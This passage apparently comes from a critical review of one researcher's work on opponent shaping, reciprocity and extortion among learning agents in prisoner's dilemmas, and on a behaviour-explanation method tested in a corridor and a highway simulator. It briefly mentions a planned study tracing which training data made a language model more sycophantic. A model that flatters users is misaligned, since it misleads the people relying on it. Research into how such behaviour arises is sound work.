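| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates about 71% of the time. It gains 1.29 points per round and its partner gains 0.43. The partner can refuse to cooperate, but then it loses its own gain too, so a selfish partner does best by cooperating every time.

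Rachum didn't give the rewards for the September run. If they were the same as in the 2022 script, agent 0 gained 2 × 0.51 − 0.74 = 0.28 per round over mutual defection, and agent 1 gained 2 × 0.74 − 0.51 = 0.97. But the POLA paper uses different rewards in its own prisoner's dilemma with full memory, which would make the gains about 0.09 and 0.32. With either set of rewards, agent 1 gained roughly three and a half times as much as agent 0.

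Agent 1 gained more than agent 0, but both gained less than they would have if they had always cooperated. With the script's rewards, agent 1 gained 0.97, compared with 1 for each agent under full cooperation. With the POLA paper's rewards, the figures are 0.32 and 0.33.

Rachum referred to the pattern as "ZD extortion", but unequal gains don't prove that either agent used a zero-determinant strategy. Two agents that ignored each other and cooperated at random 74% and 51% of the time would have earned the same amounts as these two did. A zero-determinant strategy enforces a linear relationship between the two players' scores against every partner, and one pair of scores isn't enough to establish that. A good test would be to freeze agent 1, play it against partners that cooperate at different rates, and see whether the scores fall on a straight line through mutual defection.

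According to Rachum, agent 0 cooperated more because it knew that agent 1 would otherwise punish it. That's plausible, but Rachum plotted only how often each agent cooperated, not how it responded to the other's moves. Agent 0's cooperation rate of 0.74 is also odd, because the best response to textbook extortion is to cooperate every time. Perhaps agent 0, which was also a shaper, was withholding some cooperation to get better terms from agent 1.

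Rachum wrote that different agents came out on top in different runs, as in the dominance hierarchies, but showed only this run. With neural networks, the extortion wasn't stable.

### Viola

The next month, after finally studying the objective function, Rachum announced Viola, a new opponent-shaping algorithm that works on the same basic principle as POLA. He kept the difference secret for a future paper, but wrote that agents were becoming "more reciprocal with less training".

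The update doesn't support this with a comparison to POLA. It shows one run in which three agents each played separate games against the other two. Between epochs 80 and 200 of training, the cooperation rates of agents 0 and 1 seemed to respond to each other, which Rachum called highly reciprocal. Between epochs 30 and 65, agent 0 kept cooperating while agent 1 defected, and Rachum didn't know why.

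Even the stretch where the agents seem responsive is weak evidence of reciprocity, because two agents could become more cooperative at the same time without either reacting to the other's moves within a game. Rachum already had a separate measure of reciprocity for each opponent and had plotted reciprocity in July, so a direct comparison of POLA and Viola should have been possible.

Viola still has no published paper that would settle the question. Rachum was exhausted after the breakthrough, paused the core research in November 2024, and by autumn 2025 had moved from social behaviour to a method for explaining what agents learn. The monthly updates from January to April 2026 don't mention Viola, and both research directions Rachum named in April are about explanation.

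### Teams made to order

Between the pause and the change of direction, Rachum tried to get agents to form teams. In the first experiment, from January 2025, six agents numbered 0 to 5 played the prisoner's dilemma against randomly assigned opponents for 50 rounds at a time, without knowing whom they were playing. Rachum wrote that the opponent-shaping algorithm would usually lead most or all agents in such a game to learn to reciprocate and cooperate.

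Rachum then added a rule that if an odd-numbered and an even-numbered agent both cooperated, neither got the reward for cooperating, and both received a signal that they had lost it. The population split into an odd team and an even team, and agents cooperated often within their own team but rarely with the other.

This is hardly surprising, since the rule removes the benefit of cooperating across the divide and the signal lets agents detect when they've crossed it. Rachum had complained that Baker's training coerced agents into teams, and this environment coerces them much more. But Rachum presented it as a warm-up for testing a way to visualise teams, not as a research result, and it's reasonable for that purpose.

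A second environment also produced two teams, one of agents 3, 4, 6 and 7 and the other of agents 2 and 5. Agents joined and left teams during training. Rachum described this environment as less artificial, though still too artificial. Its result could be the more interesting one, but Rachum withheld the rules, so it's impossible to tell how much of the split the agents produced themselves. The next attempt, in a gridworld, didn't even produce reciprocity.

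In May 2025, at the start of the internship at Berkeley, Rachum studied why the agents' cooperation rates oscillated. The update reports no findings. One possible cause is that reciprocity stops mattering when everyone cooperates, because agents that reciprocate then behave like agents that always cooperate. If *r* drifts below one half, defecting earns more reward again, and cooperation falls until the agents relearn to retaliate. Measuring *r* through a full cycle would test this explanation.

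### Simpler ways to get cooperation

Meanwhile, other researchers were making opponent shaping simpler. One method, Advantage Alignment, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 and is summarised on *Juan Duque*, the Mila profile page of one of its developers. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the policy would on average in the same situation. Advantage Alignment makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit both sides. Its developers proved that LOLA already does this implicitly and reported state-of-the-art results in a range of social dilemmas, including a negotiation game.

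The method also avoids much of the difficult mathematics that had held Rachum up. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a LessWrong post, describes it as a simple first-order update, without LOLA's derivatives of derivatives. Beating POLA would therefore no longer be enough for Viola if a simpler published method does as well.

Another ICLR 2025 paper, on learning-aware policy gradients, helps explain why shaping leads to cooperation. Its agents learn over a horizon long enough to include several of their partner's learning steps. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that an agent does best against an independent learner by extorting it. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, until both cooperate. The training population therefore needs independent learners, so that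 agents learn to extort, and other shapers, so that this extortion leads to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues then showed that agents can learn to cooperate without special shaping methods. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, adding two points to each of the 2022 script's rewards, which leaves the game strategically the same. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It saw the history of the game but not who its partner was. The researchers tried two training algorithms, including A2C, a standard method for independent learners, and both led to cooperation across ten runs.

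The agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers removed the random programs, and also when they kept the programs but told each agent whom it was facing. According to the paper, an agent with varied, unidentified partners has to work out during the game what its partner is like and adapt. An agent that adapts can be extorted, so the learners start extorting each other and end up cooperating.

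To check this, the researchers froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the random programs and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points per round with one algorithm and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When they then trained two extorters against each other, both moved towards cooperation, but with A2C some of these pairs later collapsed into mutual defection.

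This result qualifies the pessimism about independent learners, because they can learn to cooperate if their training partners are varied enough. It also suggests that extortion between two capable learners is a temporary stage, which fits Rachum's observation that extortion was unstable with neural networks. The stable rates of 0.74 and 0.51 may be largely due to the simplified agents.

If ordinary training with varied partners is enough for two agents to cooperate, a new shaping algorithm like Viola has to offer something more, such as learning faster or getting agents to form teams. Weis and colleagues studied only pairs, so they leave open whether ordinary training also produces teams. Rachum could test this by adding random programs to a population of six ordinary learners, without the odd-and-even rule, and seeing whether teams form.

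## Why did reciprocity fail to appear in a gridworld, and can such failures be explained?

The odd and even teams of January 2025 formed because Rachum's rules forced them to. The next month, Rachum tried a more neutral test in a gridworld, a game in which agents move around a two-dimensional grid, as in Pac-Man. The agents ate berries and played one-on-one, in random pairs drawn from a population. Rachum kept the rest of the rules secret.

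Rachum had hoped to see teams right away. None formed, and the agents didn't even show reciprocity, which he considers a precondition for the kind of team he wants. At the end of February he was still trying to find out why.

### What could have gone wrong

The game may have given the agents no reason to reciprocate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player depends on the other for its best rewards. In a berry game, an agent might eat just as well whatever its partner does, so it would gain nothing by reciprocating. Checking this explanation requires the game's rules.

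Another is delay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner can respond in the very next round, but on a grid it might have to walk somewhere first. Take the simplified game from the discussion of LOLA, where cooperating costs 1 point now and the partner's response is worth 2*r* points. If the response comes *k* steps later, and agents value a reward 5% less for every step they have to wait, the gain from cooperating is

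2*r* × 0.95ᵏ − 1

With a delay of ten steps, *r* has to exceed about 0.84 for cooperation to be worthwhile. With a delay of fourteen steps or more, cooperation isn't worthwhile even with a perfect reciprocator. Reciprocity is possible on a grid, since POLA agents learned it in the coin game, but that grid was only three cells wide.

The neural network is another possible cause. Gridworlds call for convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, and Rachum had never combined one with Viola, his opponent-shaping algorithm. A reciprocating agent also needs information about its partner's earlier actions, which a single picture of the grid might not show. A quick check would be to draw the ordinary prisoner's dilemma as a picture and train the same network on it. If the agents reciprocated there, the network would probably not be the cause.

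Random pairing is a less likely cause, since Rachum usually got reciprocity from randomly paired agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

Rachum didn't establish any of these causes in the February update. The June 2025 update is about oscillating cooperation rates and doesn't return to the berries.

### Experience Breakdown

Rachum built a tool for questions of this kind. In February 2026, he recalled developing it because his agents weren't reciprocating in "a multi-agent setup" and he wanted to know, for example, whether the environment gave them any incentive to be nice. He didn't name the setup, so it's unclear whether it was the berry game. He wrote that the tool worked, but not what he learned from it about the agents.

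The tool was first called "breakdown and steerage" and became Experience Breakdown in January 2026. The user defines a number that measures how strongly an agent shows some behaviour. As Rachum described it in October 2025, the method then finds the timesteps in training that most encouraged that behaviour. Steerage is how much each timestep encouraged the behaviour, with negative values for timesteps that discouraged it.

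The BXRL paper contains a calculation of this kind, adapted from a 2025 method by Yuzheng Hu and colleagues. Rachum's later account of what went wrong suggests that steerage works in much the same way. Each experience pushes the network's weights in some direction, and the calculation compares this with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. The score is the dot product of the two, which is positive if they roughly agree and negative if they roughly oppose each other.

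Suppose an agent defects after its partner cooperates and gets more reward than it expected. Training makes that response more likely, so the experience has negative steerage for reciprocity. If the agent defects after its partner defects and gets more reward than expected, the steerage is positive. An agent that fails to reciprocate might have had many experiences with negative steerage, which would suggest that the incentives caused the failure, or hardly any experiences in which retaliation brought more reward than expected.

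The calculation covers only the current round of training, though, so it misses the later effects on a partner's learning that opponent shaping depends on.

Rachum had announced an earlier interpretability method in October 2024, alongside Viola, to explain why one agent kept cooperating with another that was defecting. For each epoch of training, the method looked for the states in which changes in the agent's behaviour had most increased its reward, and for the action responsible for the largest gain. It is probably the forerunner of Experience Breakdown, because the two have the same purpose and Rachum tried both on the same kind of corridor. But the earlier method traced gains in reward, whereas Experience Breakdown can trace any behaviour the user can measure, including behaviour that reduces the agent's reward.

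### The wrong question in a corridor

The corridor comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard RL textbook. An agent moves left or right at each step along a row of cells, with a goal at the right-hand end. In one cell the controls are reversed, and the agent can't tell which cell it is in. In 2024 Rachum used his method to identify the reversed cell and explain the agent's learning through it, and this still worked after he raised the number of ordinary cells from three to ten.

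A year later, Rachum asked his mailing list which single timestep had steered the agent most towards choosing left. He reported that it was a step in cell 6, next to the goal in cell 7, where going left is a mistake. This is surprising because left is the correct move only in the reversed cell.

Suppose that the agent loses 1 point per step and that its return (its total reward from a given point on) averages −20. If it goes left from cell 6 and then right twice, it reaches the goal in three steps. Its return is −3, which is 17 better than average, so the training algorithm makes left more likely. Going right immediately would have returned −1, but the algorithm compares each return with the agent's estimated average, not with the return from the other move. A blind agent has only one such estimate for the whole corridor. In the reversed cell, left is the correct move, but the goal is further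 away, so the return is lower.

The algorithm still learns the correct lesson from cell 6 overall. When the agent goes right from that cell, the return beats the average by 19. If it goes left and right equally often, pushes of 17 towards left and 19 towards right leave a net push of 2 towards right, because the average cancels out and only the difference between the two moves remains. Rachum concluded that he had been asking the wrong question. Adding up the steerage for each cell would have given a sensible answer, while ranking single timesteps mostly shows where the agent was.

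### From limping robots to behaviour measures

Rachum planned to demonstrate the method on language models next, by finding the training data that made a model more sycophantic. To prepare, he trained DistilGPT2, a small model, to continue sentences, and rewarded it for using many different words starting with S. The reward rose, crashed around epoch 300 and recovered, for reasons Rachum didn't understand. The model's sentences also stopped making sense. By February 2026 he had switched to a driving simulation and had not reported using Experience Breakdown on a language model.

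He had also started reading the literature on explainable reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to explain what RL agents do, and found that it didn't cover his question. He counted six things that its methods are meant to explain: a model's weights, its objectives, one action, one sequence of actions, the whole policy, and the change in the policy from one epoch to the next.

Rachum illustrates what is missing with a robot that limps when it should walk straight. No single movement is the limp, and each movement might make sense on its own. The robot also limps in many conditions, so an explanation of one occasion might not hold for the others. Choosing a movement to explain also doesn't specify what is surprising about it. An explanation of the whole policy, by contrast, covers everything the robot does and may barely address the limp.

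This led to the BXRL paper, short for "Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning". Rachum and his coauthors treat a behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes, which can be restricted to particular situations. A behaviour measure is any function

*m* : Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. It takes in a policy and returns one number, which is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For tailgating, the measure might be the average probability that a driving agent doesn't slow down when it is close to the car ahead. "Why does this agent tailgate?" then becomes "Why is *m* high for this policy?"

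Rachum's reciprocity formula is one of the examples in the paper's table, and the difference *r* also qualifies as a behaviour measure.

Measuring reciprocity in the berry game would be harder, because no move there is labelled "cooperate". A researcher might compare how often an agent leaves a berry when its partner has just left one and when its partner has just taken one. But the researcher would have to choose the situations, which Rachum and his coauthors admit can be very difficult. In their example of overtaking, one policy might change lanes 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres, so a measure built around the first would miss the second. A policy may also behave arbitrarily in situations it never visits, and many behaviours consist of several actions at different times. Measuring reciprocity on a grid would probably involve all of these problems.

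### Three methods that might be adapted

The paper takes three existing explanation methods and works out what would happen if a behaviour measure replaced the quantity each was built to explain, but it doesn't implement any of them.

Hu and colleagues' method scores training experiences by how much they contributed to one action in one state, or to the agent's overall reward. Rachum and his coauthors acknowledge that the single-action version is already close to what they want. They change it to cover many states. Rachum's earlier remark that nobody had developed such a technique was therefore too strong if he meant that the calculation was new as well as the question.

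SVERL-P instead measures how much an agent's performance relies on each feature of its observation. It hides different combinations of features from the policy and divides the credit among them using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint gain fairly. For example, a tit-for-tat agent might see the round number and its partner's last move. Its *r* is 1 when the partner's move is visible and 0 when the move is hidden and the agent can't react to it. Seeing the round number makes no difference, so the partner's move gets all the credit. In the berry game, a method like this could show whether the agents were using any information about their partners.

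The computation required doubles with every added feature, and the paper puts the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 features. Each observation in its driving simulation contains 25 numbers, which gives more than 33 million combinations. Treating each vehicle's five numbers as one feature would cut the total to 32.

COUNTERPOL searches for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level. The same search could target a measure of behaviour, such as *r*, instead of performance. If an agent cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 60% after defection, its *r* is 0.3. If both situations count equally, the smallest change that doubles *r*, by the paper's measure of distance between policies, raises the first figure to about 95% and lowers the second to about 35%. Most of the change is in how the agent responds to defection. A researcher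 could learn from this what more reciprocity would look like, but not why training didn't produce it.

### A highway where the method failed

Rachum rebuilt an existing driving simulation in JAX to test Experience Breakdown on something more impressive than a corridor. JAX is a programming library that can calculate how a result changes with a network's weights. In the rebuilt simulation, *HighJax*, the agent drives on a four-lane highway with fifty cars ahead of it. It can move left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. A user who spots odd behaviour in a recorded episode can mark which actions count as that behaviour, and the program will score every later policy on it.

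The agent loses 1 point for a collision, which also ends the episode. It earns up to 0.4 points per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right. In the paper's training run, the agent first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million timesteps. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, because it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the extra collisions.

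Rachum and his coauthors picked six moments at which the agent was two timesteps from a crash. Their collision measure is the average probability that a policy takes the fatal action in those moments. An agent that chose at random among the five actions would score 0.2. The measure is a proof of concept, not a crash rate, because a policy could score badly on it and still crash rarely if it never got into such positions.

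Experience Breakdown was supposed to explain behaviours like this one. A few days before the paper was due, Rachum reported that he couldn't get it to work. In almost all of his attempts, the output didn't explain anything.

He suspected two causes. One is that training doesn't move the network in the direction that the raw experiences push it. PPO, the training algorithm, limits how far a policy can change at once, and the optimizer, which turns the pushes into changes in the weights, carries over momentum from earlier updates. In some runs this added a consistent bias over hundreds of epochs, rather than just the random noise Rachum had expected, so steerage could be negative while the behaviour was increasing.

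Momentum alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch between predicted and actual effects, because with the usual settings it fades within dozens of updates. Adam, the optimizer that PPO programs generally use, also rescales each weight's changes separately, which could bias the result for much longer. Suppose a behaviour rises by 2 for each unit increase in one weight and by 1 for each unit increase in another, and the experiences push the weights by +1 and −3. The predicted effect is 2 − 3 = −1. If the optimizer evens out the two pushes to +1 and −1, the actual effect is 2 − 1 = +1. Training with plain gradient descent and no limits on policy change would test whether momentum, rescaling or those limits cause the mismatch.

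The other suspected cause is weight-sharing. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so an experience on an empty stretch of road could make the agent more likely to accelerate into the car ahead. Rachum often found that experiences with high steerage seemed to have little to do with the behaviour. Weight-sharing may be the harder problem, because the scores could be correct. The experience on the empty road might really have contributed to the crash, but seeing it on the list wouldn't help a person understand why the agent crashed.

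### After the paper

The paper therefore became mostly about the problem and the simulator. Rachum had mixed feelings about it because it was "only a problem formulation without a solution". He noted that Experience Breakdown had worked in his multi-agent experiments in summer 2025, and suspected this was because those agents had smaller, simpler observations. That is encouraging for simple games like the prisoner's dilemma, but less so for gridworlds. Running the method on one game while gradually enlarging the observations would show where it stops working.

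Rachum submitted the paper to the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. It isn't in the conference's pre-proceedings, RLJ (2026), so the conference probably didn't accept it. A workshop at the Center for Human-Compatible AI did accept a poster about it.

In the update of 30 April 2026, Rachum did not report a fix for Experience Breakdown or a return to the reciprocity experiments, although the mission statement on his research site still listed reciprocity as a goal that May. He had chosen to work next on a way to evaluate explanation methods, so that researchers could compare them more objectively.
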